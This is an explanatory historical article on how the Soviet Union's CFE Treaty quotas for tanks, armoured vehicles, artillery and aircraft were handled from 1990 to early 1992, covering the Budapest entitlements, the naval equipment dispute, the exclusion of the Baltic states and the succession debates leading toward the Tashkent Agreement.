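# How the Soviet Union's conventional arms quotas were divided in the 1992 Tashkent Agreement

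## What the 1990 treaty limited and what the Soviet Union was allowed

The Tashkent Agreement of 15 May 1992 divided the Soviet Union's weapons quota among eight former Soviet republics: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia and Ukraine. The Soviet Union had held that quota under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. The Soviet Union had dissolved before the treaty came into force in 1992, so its successors had to work out how many tanks, guns and aircraft each could keep in Europe and how many each had to scrap. They started from figures the Soviet government had accepted in 1990 and 1991. Sources give different versions of some of these figures.

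Sixteen of the signatories belonged to NATO and six to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. For decades the Soviet Union had kept far more heavy weapons in Europe than NATO had, and the signatories declared in the preamble that they wanted to end the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensives. So they capped the equipment an invading army needs. The negotiators' mandate excluded ships and tactical nuclear weapons, and limits on troop numbers were left for later talks.

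### The five categories and their ceilings

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990) covers five categories of "treaty-limited equipment". A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. Armoured combat vehicles include troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles with a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and vehicles that carry a tank-sized gun but do not qualify as tanks. Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 millimetres. Combat aircraft include the reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions of armed planes, but not basic trainers. An attack helicopter is one that can aim and fire guided weapons.

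Negotiators haggled for months over such thresholds. NATO first wanted the tank category to begin at 26 tonnes and later at 20, while the Eastern side wanted 16. A higher threshold could have left light tanks out of the category.

The limits apply only in the area of application, the land of the signatories from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. A Soviet tank in Siberia did not count. Within the area the treaty sets the same ceilings for two "groups of States Parties", one for each alliance:

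- 20,000 battle tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 pieces of artillery
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

The groups stayed in place after the Warsaw Pact's members abolished the alliance in July 1991, so Poland and the Soviet Union still shared a ceiling under the treaty.

The treaty also limited each group to 16,500 tanks, 27,300 armoured vehicles and 17,000 artillery pieces in active units. The group had to keep the rest of its permitted ground equipment in designated storage sites, each with a perimeter fence and at most three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, a state had to give 42 days' notice before removing any equipment from storage.

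The treaty also limited where forces could be stationed. The negotiators drew nested zones around central Europe to stop either side from massing forces there, but countries at the northern and southern edges worried that Soviet units leaving the centre might move to their borders instead. Article V of the treaty (full text in the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*) therefore creates a flank zone. On the Eastern side, it includes Bulgaria, Romania and four Soviet military districts: Leningrad, Odessa, North Caucasus and Transcaucasus. Each group of states could keep 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units there. Bulgaria and Romania together had a quota of 2,850 tanks, which left the Soviet Union only 1,850 across all four districts. The successor states with land in the zone later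 had to divide that allowance among themselves.

### From a group ceiling to a Soviet entitlement

A ceiling shared by six states does not limit any single one of them, so Article VII requires each state to notify the others of its "maximum level for holdings" in each category, called its entitlement. The entitlements within a group may not add up to more than the group ceiling, and each state is responsible for staying within its own. This suited the East Europeans, who no longer had to coordinate their forces with Moscow to comply.

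NATO proposed that no state should hold more than 30 percent of all the equipment permitted in Europe, which is 60 percent of its own group's share. According to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate committee report on the treaty, the Soviet side wanted 35 to 40 percent and later "at least" 40. Its negotiators argued that Soviet forces now had to balance the whole of NATO alone. In September 1990 the East Europeans sided with NATO, because under a fixed group ceiling every extra Soviet tank meant one fewer for them. The two sides compromised in New York that October. Moscow accepted a share closer to NATO's figure, and in return the group ceilings for artillery, aircraft and helicopters went up, so that a smaller percentage still gave it the absolute numbers it wanted.

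Article VI, often called the sufficiency rule, limits any single state to 13,300 tanks, 20,000 armoured combat vehicles, 13,700 artillery pieces, 5,150 combat aircraft and 1,500 attack helicopters in the treaty area. The article describes these limits as "approximately one-third" of the total, which is accurate for tanks, though the aircraft limit is nearly 38 percent. Only the Soviet Union had forces large enough for the rule to matter.

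The six Eastern states then divided their ceilings in the *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990), which they signed in Budapest on 3 November, about two weeks before the Paris ceremony. NATO's members settled their own division informally. The Budapest Agreement was a treaty in its own right, with these entitlements:

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
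|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soviet Union | 13,150 | 20,000 | 13,175 | 5,150 | 1,500 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 2,150 | 1,610 | 460 | 130 |
| Bulgaria | 1,475 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 235 | 67 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1,435 | 2,050 | 1,150 | 345 | 75 |
| Romania | 1,375 | 2,100 | 1,475 | 430 | 120 |
| Hungary | 835 | 1,700 | 840 | 180 | 108 |
| Total | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 6,800 | 2,000 |

The totals match the group ceilings exactly, so the Soviet successor states had no unused Eastern allowance to draw on. Unless another Eastern state gave up part of its quota, they could share only the Soviet quotas in the top row.

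This also explains why sources disagree about the Soviet quota. The fact sheet in the White House's *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990) lists "country ceilings" of 13,300 tanks and 13,700 artillery pieces, which are the Article VI limits for any single state. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) explains that the Soviet Union had settled for less at Budapest, where its entitlement was set at 13,150 tanks and 13,175 artillery pieces. A state may not exceed its entitlement, so the division at Tashkent should be measured from these lower figures. In the other three categories, the Soviet entitlement equaled the Article VI limit.

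Moscow could have returned to 13,300 tanks only if another Eastern state gave up 150. The treaty requires 90 days' notice of any change in an entitlement, and an increase that would break a group ceiling needs a matching cut elsewhere in the group. The Budapest rules were stricter. Interested states had 14 days to respond to a request for an increase. If they disagreed, the requesting state had to call consultations, and it could go ahead only if all the interested states consented. If a country kept fewer tanks than it was entitled to, its neighbours could not claim the unused share.

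At Budapest the Soviet government also said it would keep up to 2,650 tanks, 2,080 armoured vehicles and 2,350 artillery pieces of its quota in storage. That was roughly three-quarters of the group's storage allowance. The other five states postponed dividing the rest. The agreement has clauses on amendment and withdrawal, but none on what happens if a party breaks up into several states.

### What the Soviet Union had to destroy

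An entitlement is the number of items a state may keep. A state's reduction liability is the number it must get rid of to come down to that level. Under Article VIII, the minimum liability is the state's holdings at signature or when the treaty came into force, whichever is greater, minus its entitlement. Moving tanks out of Europe after signing therefore did not reduce the liability.

Signatories had 90 days to correct the data they handed over in November 1990. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, published the figures as revised in February 1991, and the Soviet sums come out as follows:

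| Category | Declared holdings | Entitlement | Reduction liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Battle tanks | 20,725 | 13,150 | 7,575 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 29,890 | 20,000 | 9,890 |
| Artillery | 13,938 | 13,175 | 763 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,611 | 5,150 | 1,461 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,481 | 1,500 | 0 |

Some accounts start from 20,694 tanks, the figure before the correction. The Soviet Union could even have added 19 helicopters. The required cut in artillery looks oddly small beside the cut in tanks, for reasons that emerged during the dispute over the data.

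The treaty gave states 40 months from entry into force to complete their reductions, with 25 percent due within 16 months and 60 percent within 28. The Soviet Union therefore had to eliminate about 1,900 tanks by the first deadline and a total of 4,545 by the second. Crews could cut tanks up, blow them up, deform them or smash them with a wrecking ball, and they could convert a limited number into bulldozers, cranes or fire engines. Foreign inspectors had the right to watch. The United States could avoid destroying its own equipment by transferring its surplus to allies, who would scrap older equipment instead.

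### The missing equipment and the pledges of June 1991

The result of the subtraction depends on the accuracy of the starting figure. Delegates exchanged data books in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, and within days NATO governments objected to the Soviet data. *From Treaty Signature to Ratification*, a chapter of a US official history, reports that American officials put the discrepancy with earlier Soviet data at 20,000 to 40,000 items. The number of Soviet units and sites open to routine inspection had also dropped, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

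Much of the missing equipment had been moved east of the Urals. The Soviet government later reported moving 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces there between January 1989 and the signing. About a third went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and most of the rest into storage. Soviet diplomats said the moves followed from the withdrawal from Eastern Europe and from cuts Moscow had already announced, and they pointed out that their foreign minister had sent Washington the details in October. Some governments still called it circumvention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought both accounts were partly true, because the withdrawals were real but the defence establishment also did not want to destroy its weapons. The treaty counted only equipment that was in Europe on the day of signature, so it did not count what had been moved.

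Excluding equipment that had stayed in Europe but moved to other services was harder to justify. The Soviet High Command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and given hundreds more tanks and guns to a new coastal defence force. It had also assigned armoured vehicles to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. But Article III counts all equipment in the five categories within the treaty area, apart from listed exceptions, and none of those exceptions is for naval equipment. All the other signatories read it that way, including the Soviet Union's former allies. Moscow had a stronger case for the Strategic Rocket Forces' vehicles, because Article III exempts armoured vehicles that belong to internal security forces.

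Ratification stalled. In May 1991 Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders not to come home until he had solved the problem, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. The American and Soviet foreign ministers reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June, and all 22 signatories endorsed it on 14 June.

The deal counted naval tanks toward the Soviet limit in practice without making Moscow concede the legal point. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which is legally binding but formally outside the treaty, capped the equipment of the two naval forces and committed Moscow to keeping the rest of its forces below the Soviet entitlement by the same number. With 933 tanks in naval units, the other forces could have 12,217, which kept the total at 13,150.

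The Soviet government also promised to reduce its holdings by as many items as the naval units had held when the treaty was signed, on top of its existing reduction liability. The coastal defence forces had 813 tanks, 972 armoured vehicles and 846 artillery pieces, and the naval infantry had 120, 753 and 234, for a total of 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. *Reduction Years*, another chapter of the US official history, gives the armoured vehicle total as 972, but that is the coastal defence figure alone. The mistake is easy to make because the Soviet government also undertook to destroy 972 armoured vehicles or convert them to civilian use. The other 753 only had to be modified so that they could no longer carry an infantry squad, which took them out of the treaty's limits.

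The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of the tanks, the artillery and those 972 vehicles inside the area of application. It could withdraw the other half beyond the Urals, provided it destroyed or converted an equal number there. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers that did not count towards the limits. To close the loophole permanently, the statement also provides that land-based equipment in the area counts whichever service it belongs to, unless a text expressly exempts it.

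Including the naval items raised the required Soviet reductions to 8,508 tanks, 11,615 armoured vehicles, 1,843 artillery pieces and 1,461 aircraft. The total was 23,427 items, consistent with the Senate committee's "about 23,000". The naval items more than doubled the required cut in artillery.

The Soviet Union made a separate pledge about the equipment already beyond the Urals. Its representative gave the pledge in the Joint Consultative Group, the body in Vienna where the parties settle questions about carrying out the treaty, and the text is in *CFE Statements*. Between 1991 and 1995 the Soviet Union would destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there, about a quarter of what it had moved. It would not build a strategic reserve from the remainder, or store it in sets ready for whole formations to pick up. This pledge was weaker than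 the naval one because it was only politically binding and because inspectors had no rights east of the Urals, so NATO would have to check it by satellite.

Six months later, the Soviet government that had made these promises no longer existed. The new states had not agreed who owned the equipment or who would destroy it, and the liabilities they eventually declared for tanks and armoured vehicles were together lower than the Soviet total.

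## Why the Baltic states were left out, August to October 1991

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union before it dissolved. Western governments recognised their independence after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, and the Soviet government followed in early September. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, records that foreign ministers meeting in Moscow on 10 September agreed that the three could join the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum covering nearly all of Europe.

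The Soviet army was still in all three countries, which left a gap in the CFE Treaty. The treaty's limits applied only on the territory of its signatories. The Baltic states had not signed, and their territory no longer belonged to a state that had. On a literal reading, a Soviet tank in Riga no longer counted toward the limits, just as one in Siberia did not.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,725 tanks Moscow had declared were on Baltic soil. If those tanks were no longer counted, Moscow could argue that it had to destroy only 6,575 tanks instead of 7,575. It could also move more tanks into the Baltic states without breaking any limit. The United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of the three countries in 1940, and some senators disliked a treaty that treated the countries as Soviet territory. American officials had already used the same argument in reply, saying that leaving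 out the Soviet Union's Baltic military district would have rewarded Moscow for crowding forces into it.

### What the Baltic governments wanted

None of the three states wanted to join the treaty, though that would have been the simplest solution. They regarded the Soviet forces as armies of occupation and feared that taking part would lend the troops' presence some legitimacy.

The treaty's terms gave the Baltic governments some reason to worry. A party with another party's forces on its territory is a "host" state, with duties when inspectors arrive, so a Baltic signatory would have become host to troops it had not invited. But the treaty also bans stationing forces on another member's territory without its consent. Membership would therefore have given the three governments another legal complaint against Moscow, though they already held that the troops were there illegally under general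 international law. Anatolijs Gorbunovs, the chairman of Latvia's parliament, told a CSCE summit in July 1992 that the army's presence was "illegal because it was deployed without asking consent". His speech is in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1992), a collection from a US government translation service. The Baltic Assembly's *2nd appeal* (1992), which members of the three parliaments had issued that May, called for immediate and unconditional withdrawal.

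If the Baltic states had become members, any quota for them would also have had to come out of another member's, because the Budapest division had left nothing spare. Because the three stayed out, the eight republics that met at Tashkent could divide the whole Soviet quota.

The Baltic governments did want the treaty to keep limiting the Soviet forces on their land. They asked that those forces' equipment still count against the Soviet ceilings and that Moscow destroy it under the treaty's rules where possible. Counting the equipment served their interests, because a tank kept in Latvia would take up quota that the Soviet army could have used at home.

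Western governments did not insist that the Baltic states join the treaty. British officials discussed it in Estonia in mid-October, and ambassadors held talks with the Latvian and Lithuanian governments. In December a British minister told Parliament that it was for the Baltic states to decide whether to join (Hansard).

### The statement of 18 October 1991

American diplomats in Moscow informally suggested an agreed statement, the method used to settle the dispute over naval equipment in June, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry was willing. On 18 October the Joint Consultative Group met in Vienna, the chairman read out the statements, and the delegates accepted them without comment. The full text is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), the record of its hearings that November.

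The parties first acknowledged that "in view of the sovereignty" of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the treaty's area of application does not include those countries. The three governments, which had not signed the treaty, therefore took on no duties under it. The Soviet Union, along with the other parties, formally acknowledged that the three countries were sovereign.

The Soviet Union then committed to treat all its equipment in the treaty's categories on Baltic territory "on or after 19 November, 1990" as subject to every provision of the treaty. It would report this equipment as part of its holdings and count it towards its reduction liability. The commitment would last as long as the treaty.

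The date is that of the Paris signing. A tank that had been in Lithuania on that day still counted even if the army had since moved it, and a tank that arrived later would count too. Moscow also could not reduce its liability by giving surplus tanks to the new Baltic armies, because transfers to non-members do not count as reductions under the treaty.

The Soviet commitment also covered the June 1991 pledges on naval equipment. This mattered on the Lithuanian coast, where a motor rifle division at Klaipėda had become a coastal defence division of the Baltic Fleet in 1989, according to the Fandom wiki article *Baltic Military District*. If the commitment had not covered those pledges, Moscow could have reopened the argument over whether naval units counted.

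The other 21 signatories made matching statements, which turned a Soviet promise into an agreement among all the parties. They did not amend the treaty. An amendment would have reopened a text that three countries had already ratified.

The parties acknowledged that inspectors would need "the consent and cooperation" of the three states to reach the equipment, since the parties had no power to promise entry to land that was no longer in the treaty area.

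The chairman's closing paragraph calls the agreement legally binding, provides for its deposit alongside the instruments of ratification, and adds that it "will not be considered a precedent". The parties did not explain why they ruled out a precedent, but the most likely reason is the other republics. If Ukraine had left the treaty area on the same terms, a large army could have escaped the limits. The Baltic exclusion was tolerable because the heavy weapons there belonged to the Soviet Union, which was still bound by the treaty.

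### Who answered for the equipment

Even before October, the treaty counted equipment against the quota of the country that owned it, rather than the country where it stood. Soviet tanks in Poland and eastern Germany therefore counted against the Soviet quota. But this rule applied only inside the treaty's area of application. The October statement extended it to land the treaty no longer covered, so the Soviet Union remained responsible for its equipment there.

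Treaty members normally had to admit inspectors whether they owned the equipment or hosted it. The Soviet Union still had to accept inspections of its equipment in the Baltic states, but it no longer controlled their borders. The Baltic governments did, and they had no treaty duty to let inspectors in.

American senators had noticed this problem before the statement was made. On 8 October Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and John Warner, its senior Republican, sent the administration eight questions about Baltic independence, along with others on Ukraine. James Woolsey, who had been the chief US negotiator, had told their staff in September that a binding side agreement would be necessary if the three states stayed out. The senators asked whether the Senate should wait for that agreement, as it had during the naval dispute, or approve the treaty with a condition. They suggested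 that the condition could require Soviet equipment in the Baltics to count against the group ceilings and the sufficiency rule, and to remain open to inspection. They also asked which government would host inspectors.

In its answers of 22 October, the State Department argued that no condition was necessary because the Vienna statement had already dealt with how to count Soviet equipment in the three countries. That equipment would count against the group ceilings, the sufficiency rule and the Soviet entitlement. The administration also rejected the comparison with the naval dispute, arguing that Moscow had plainly violated the counting rules and undermined the treaty in that case, whereas Baltic independence left the central provisions workable. A condition that needed the explicit agreement of the other 21 signatories might unravel the whole text.

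The department's answer on inspections was weaker. The Soviet Union would have to carry out the duties of the inspected state as far as arrangements with the Baltic governments allowed, but those arrangements did not yet exist. In early talks, Baltic leaders had said they were willing to admit inspectors to any Soviet equipment still in their countries once the treaty was in force. The department conceded that it was not certain they would accept the same obligations as a treaty member. When the committee opened its hearings on 4 November, the counting rule was binding, but checking compliance still depended on voluntary cooperation.

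That goodwill could reasonably be expected, because the three governments had good reason to want foreigners watching the Soviet army. A later Baltic defence agreement, in a document from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), lists international inspection of the Russian-controlled troops as a matter for joint work. It also lists participation in the CFE Treaty as a topic for coordination, so the refusal of 1991 may not have been meant to be permanent.

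Nunn called the October agreement encouraging, then turned to the harder question of what an independent Ukraine would do. The Senate approved ratification on 25 November by 90 to 4, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 273*.

### How much equipment was involved

A reliable count of the tanks and guns in the Baltic states in October 1991 is hard to find. The Vienna statement contains no figures. The Independent put the number of Soviet troops in the region at about 150,000 in 1991. That suggests a substantial stock of equipment, but the amount can't be calculated from troop numbers because a tank regiment has far more armour than a radar crew.

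The Klaipėda division may have had about 271 tanks, more than the 220 that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia each received at Tashkent. The Soviet coastal defence forces west of the Urals had 813 tanks, and in 1992 the successor states assigned exactly a third of them, 271, to Ukrainian territory and the rest to Russia. The estimate assumes that these forces consisted of three equally equipped divisions, including the one at Klaipėda. It covers only one formation among several, but it shows that the stakes were more than symbolic.

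### From Soviet to Russian responsibility

The Soviet Union dissolved about ten weeks after promising to count the equipment. The equipment was then in the three Baltic states, which were outside the treaty.

Article 1 of the Tashkent Agreement, formally the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992), gave Russia the rights and obligations for forces and equipment in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Germany, pending their withdrawal to Russian territory. If equipment went to another successor state instead, that state became responsible for it, so a tank moved from Lithuania to Belarus would count towards the Belarusian quota. At Oslo in June 1992, all the treaty's members, now including the eight successors, reaffirmed the October statement.

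The Baltic governments also held Russia responsible for the Soviet army on their territory. At the CSCE summit in July 1992, Lithuania stated that responsibility for the army's arrival and continued presence lay with the Soviet Union, whose rights and obligations Russia had inherited. Lithuania was thinking of compensation for the occupation as well as the army's tanks.

This responsibility meant that equipment left in the Baltics used up part of Russia's own share. A study by a research centre of the Russian parliament, which JPRS translated in August 1992, concluded that the treaty's levels and deadlines ruled out keeping the existing forces there for long. It also warned that moving many of them to Russia would be enormously expensive and might break the treaty. One likely difficulty was that the Russian land bordering Estonia and Latvia lay in the flank zone, which had a lower ceiling.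 The study therefore recommended reorganising most of the troops where they were or as they returned.

### When the troops left

The October statement set no date for withdrawal, and the Baltic states had to negotiate one with Moscow separately. On 8 September 1992 Russia and Lithuania agreed that the last 20,500 troops would leave by 31 August 1993, about a year earlier than Russia had planned, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The troops left Lithuania in 1993, and those in Estonia and Latvia left on 31 August 1994, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

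The treaty gave Russia more reason not to delay, but outside pressure probably did more to get the troops out. ERR News' *Thirty years since the last Russian forces left Estonia* credits pressure from NATO during the talks on Russia's withdrawal from Germany, which had the same deadline. Russia reached agreement with Estonia only after the United States threatened to withdraw aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian Army Pullout Means World War II Finally Ends in Baltics*. In *Russia behaves but for how long*, the analyst Jonathan Eyal noted that Russia's remaining presence consisted of a nuclear reactor in Estonia and a radar station in Latvia. Neither falls into any of the treaty's five categories.

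### What the statement left unlimited

The October statement covered Soviet equipment and, once Russia accepted the duty, Russian equipment, but no other country's. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had no entitlements and therefore no ceilings, so they could buy any number of tanks.

All 22 signatories had agreed that the Baltic states were outside the treaty's area of application, with an exception only for Soviet equipment. A Russian tank in Latvia therefore counted against Russia's limit, but a German or American tank there would not have counted against its own country's limit.

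In 1991 this looked like a remote problem, since the three countries were only beginning to build armies and foreign allies had no forces there. Filling the gap would have meant asking new governments to limit their own defence while a foreign army was still on their land. The signatories were also in a hurry. Provisional application of parts of the treaty was due to lapse on 19 November, and US Secretary of State James Baker had warned Nunn that governments would be tempted to alter the text if there was a delay. Later, when the Baltic states moved towards NATO membership, Moscow complained that the alliance could station unlimited forces close to its border. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Raises CFE, Nuclear Concerns over NATO Expansion* (2002) describes this concern.

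## Which new states would inherit the treaty, December 1991 to January 1992

The Baltic settlement depended on the Soviet Union taking responsibility for its own tanks. On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the union was breaking up and founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association that eight more republics joined that month. At a summit in Alma-Ata the eleven members promised to fulfil the obligations in Soviet treaties, but they did not say which member would take on which obligations. When the Soviet Union formally ceased to exist on 25 December, nobody knew who held the quota of 13,150 tanks or who would destroy the surplus.

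### The Senate's questions about Ukraine and Belarus

Senators Nunn and Warner had raised the problem in their letter of 8 October, which asked what would happen to the treaty if Ukraine or Byelorussia (the Soviet-era name for Belarus) became a separate state. Woolsey had told their staff that an independent Ukraine would have to join in its own right. The senators wondered whether to make that a condition of the Senate's approval, so that the treaty would become void unless Ukraine joined and agreed that its weapons counted against the Soviet allotment.

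In written answers included in the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, administration officials agreed that it "almost certainly would be necessary" for the two republics to join if they kept significant amounts of equipment, and said both had shown interest. But the officials opposed this condition, as they had opposed the Baltic one, and added that cancelling the treaty automatically might be the wrong response to events nobody could foresee.

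Nunn still had doubts when the hearings opened on 4 November. He was unsure what would happen if Ukraine insisted on its own army of 450,000, and whether Ukraine and the rest of the union would agree to count Ukrainian weapons against the Soviet quota. Ukrainians were due to vote on independence on 1 December, and he raised the option of waiting for the result.

Reginald Bartholomew, the under secretary of state for international security, told the committee that the upheaval would probably require only "technical fixes", such as new names in the list of parties. Because the treaty leaves national entitlements to the governments, new states could divide the Soviet entitlement without amending the text. Woolsey said the negotiators had deliberately loosened the treaty's bloc structure as communist governments fell, and he particularly credited the Hungarian delegation.

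Bartholomew was right about the mechanism, but it could work only once the new states accepted that the treaty bound them, and the law on whether it did was far from clear.

### The legal options

The main text on the subject was the 1978 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties, which was not in force in 1991 and which the United States had not signed. The State Department's legal adviser, Williamson (1992), acknowledged in *Treaty Succession and Related Issues* that one might speak of a lack of law. Governments could choose among four approaches, each with a different effect on the quota.

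**Russia as the continuing state.** A continuing state is the same legal person as before, even if it has a new name and less territory. *Who's bound by the former Soviet Union's arms control treaties* pointed out in December 1991 that even a dramatic change of government does not release a state from its treaties. If Russia was the Soviet Union with a new government and less land, it remained a party to the Soviet treaties.

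Russia had a strong claim to inherit the treaty because it had about three-quarters of the Soviet territory and half the population, and had taken over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council without any amendment to the UN Charter. On 13 January 1992, the Russian foreign ministry asked other governments to regard Russia as the party to all Soviet treaties "in force". The CFE Treaty was not yet in force, so the request did not literally cover it.

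If Russia had been the sole heir to the treaty, it would have held the entire Soviet quota. But Bunn and Rhinelander write in *The Arms Control Obligations of the Former Soviet Union* that this would not have bound the other republics. Ukraine, which had the second-largest army in continental Europe, would have had no limit, and Russia could have used the whole Soviet allowance for its own forces.

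Under the "continuity" rule in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, when a state breaks apart, a treaty in force for its whole territory remains in force for each of the new states. Bunn and Rhinelander favoured this rule for the former republics, apart from the Baltic states, because arms control depends on stable obligations. They also thought the republics differed from colonies, whose people had no say in the treaties their rulers made. Non-Russians had risen to high office in Moscow, including Eduard Shevardnadze, a Georgian who was foreign minister in the Soviet Union's last years.

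If continuity were applied literally, each of the eight successor states could have claimed the full Soviet quota of 13,150 tanks. Their combined claim would have been 105,200, although their group of states was allowed only 20,000. Bunn and Rhinelander saw the same danger in the 1972 treaty on missile defences, under which every republic might have claimed the 100 launchers allowed to the Soviet Union. The Vienna Convention makes an exception to continuity where succession would defeat a treaty's purpose.

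The US government presumed that Soviet treaties remained in force for the former republics, but Williamson listed the CFE Treaty among the exceptions. The treaty, like a bilateral agreement on textiles, allocated quotas to the Soviet Union as a single territory, so the new states could inherit those quotas only by dividing them.

Continuity also had a more basic problem, because Article 34 covers only treaties in force when the old state ends, and the CFE Treaty was not yet in force. Every signatory had to ratify it first, and several had not finished. Sources disagree about whether the Soviet parliament had ratified it. The US official history, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, says that the parliament did so in 1991, while Bunn and Rhinelander say that it did not.

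Under the "clean slate" rule, a new state starts with no treaties and chooses which to join, so each Soviet successor state would have had to accede to the treaty afresh to be bound by it. The Vienna Convention limits this rule to former colonies and other dependent territories. The *Restatement (Third)*, an influential American summary of foreign relations law, extends it to all new states, partly because it is hard to decide which states were colonies.

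Williamson found that a territory that broke away from a surviving state, as Panama did from Colombia in 1903, was usually not bound by that state's treaties. When a whole state dissolved into its parts, as the union of Norway and Sweden did in 1905, the treaties usually continued. He classed the Soviet case as a complete breakup. This was hard to reconcile with the US government's view that Russia was not a new state at the United Nations, although he argued that membership of organisations followed separate rules.

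With a clean slate, each republic would have had no limit and no reduction liability until it joined the treaty. It would then have needed an entitlement, which another member would have had to give up, as in the Baltic case. It might also have argued that it had owned no tanks in November 1990 and so was not responsible for the Soviet surplus.

A state may leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances if nobody foresaw the change when the parties made the treaty, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be carried out. The State Department told senators that the United States had used this doctrine only once, when President Roosevelt suspended a convention on ships' load lines during the Second World War.

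The department thought that a republic's secession would not be enough by itself to invoke the doctrine, but that a militarily significant new state's refusal to accept the treaty's limits might be. In that case, there might have been no quota left to divide. The doctrine mattered less in January 1992 than it might have later, because a government that had not yet ratified the treaty could withhold ratification.

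### Why other governments needed named heirs

The State Department had told the Senate that the treaty would impose minimal constraints on the United States and major ones on the Soviet successors. If no state inherited the Soviet reductions, NATO's members would have accepted limits and inspections that did not bind the largest armies to their east. They had little reason to bring the treaty into force on those terms.

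Negotiating a new treaty would also have been difficult. Woolsey had told the committee that the existing one came out of a few weeks in late 1990 when Moscow was still strong enough to sign and unusually willing to compromise. He did not expect another such chance in the foreseeable future. The remaining option was to keep the text and find states to take over the Soviet Union's rights and obligations under it.

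The states that inherited the treaty had to control the equipment it limited. In early January Ukraine announced that it was taking over all forces on its territory except the strategic missile forces (Rogov, Ivanov and colleagues, *Commonwealth Defense Arrangements and International Security*, 1992). Without Ukraine's consent, Russia would have had little chance of keeping a promise to destroy tanks there.

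### The meeting of 10 January 1992

The North Atlantic Cooperation Council was a new forum for NATO, its former Warsaw Pact adversaries and the states emerging from the Soviet Union. It invited its members to NATO headquarters in Brussels on 10 January. All came except Kazakhstan, according to the official history. The CIS states had never been there before.

The Russian representative, Vladimir Petrovskiy, argued that only Russia needed to ratify the treaty and that it would then negotiate the "necessary adjustments" with the other republics. Under this plan, Russia would have held the quota, and the other republics would have had to bargain with it for shares, with no standing of their own in the treaty.

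Every other delegation rejected the idea. They proposed that each new state be a successor and, once it had signed and ratified, an original party to the treaty. This was a shift for the United States, which in October had talked of Ukraine and Byelorussia "acceding". Successors would take on the Soviet Union's existing duties, whereas acceding states might have tried to negotiate their own.

After a long discussion the delegates agreed, as the Federation of American Scientists page records, on these points:

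- The treaty should enter into force without renegotiation, and the parties should carry it out in full as soon as possible.
- The new states should account for all the Soviet obligations and apportion them "in a manner acceptable to all parties to the treaty".
- Every new state with land in the area of application should ratify.
- Any updating of the text should wait until the treaty was in force.
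- Entry into force should come by the CSCE's Helsinki conference, planned for March to July 1992, if possible.
- The working group should continue to meet.

NATO (1992) summed up the result as a "phased approach" to bringing the treaty into force.

The second point had the most influence on what followed. The new states had to account for all of the Soviet obligations, so no part could lapse because no state had taken it on. The division also had to be acceptable to all parties, so Turkey or Norway could object to a share that put too many tanks near its border. But the delegates did not agree on a formula for the shares or set a procedure in case the new states could not agree.

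American officials repeated the plan when Bartholomew led a delegation to Moscow, Kyiv, Minsk and Alma-Ata later that month. The National Security Archive's *Points for January 15-21 Meetings* (1992), their talking points, proposes a separate solution for each treaty instead of relying on "legal theories" of succession. For the CFE Treaty, the new states would divide the Soviet entitlements, reduction obligations and data among themselves. Those with land in the treaty area would ratify, and all the parties would then meet in Vienna to approve their participation.

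The Americans could also offer the $400 million that Congress had authorised to help destroy Soviet weapons, provided the president certified that each recipient was committed to complying with all relevant arms control agreements.

Russia held on to the idea of a special role for a time. On 16 January, at a CIS meeting in Minsk, its CFE negotiator, Valery Shustov, declared that Russia would coordinate inspections and reductions for all the CIS states. The other states, especially Ukraine, refused.

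On 30 January the CSCE admitted ten CIS states, all the members except Russia. In letters they signed on joining, they pledged to "move forward promptly with the ratification of the CFE Treaty" and to assume the Soviet Union's obligations under it. Georgia, which later received a share at Tashkent, had not joined the CIS and was not among the ten. The ten states made these pledges before anyone knew what share of the Soviet quotas each would receive.

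### How the Lisbon Protocol handled nuclear weapons

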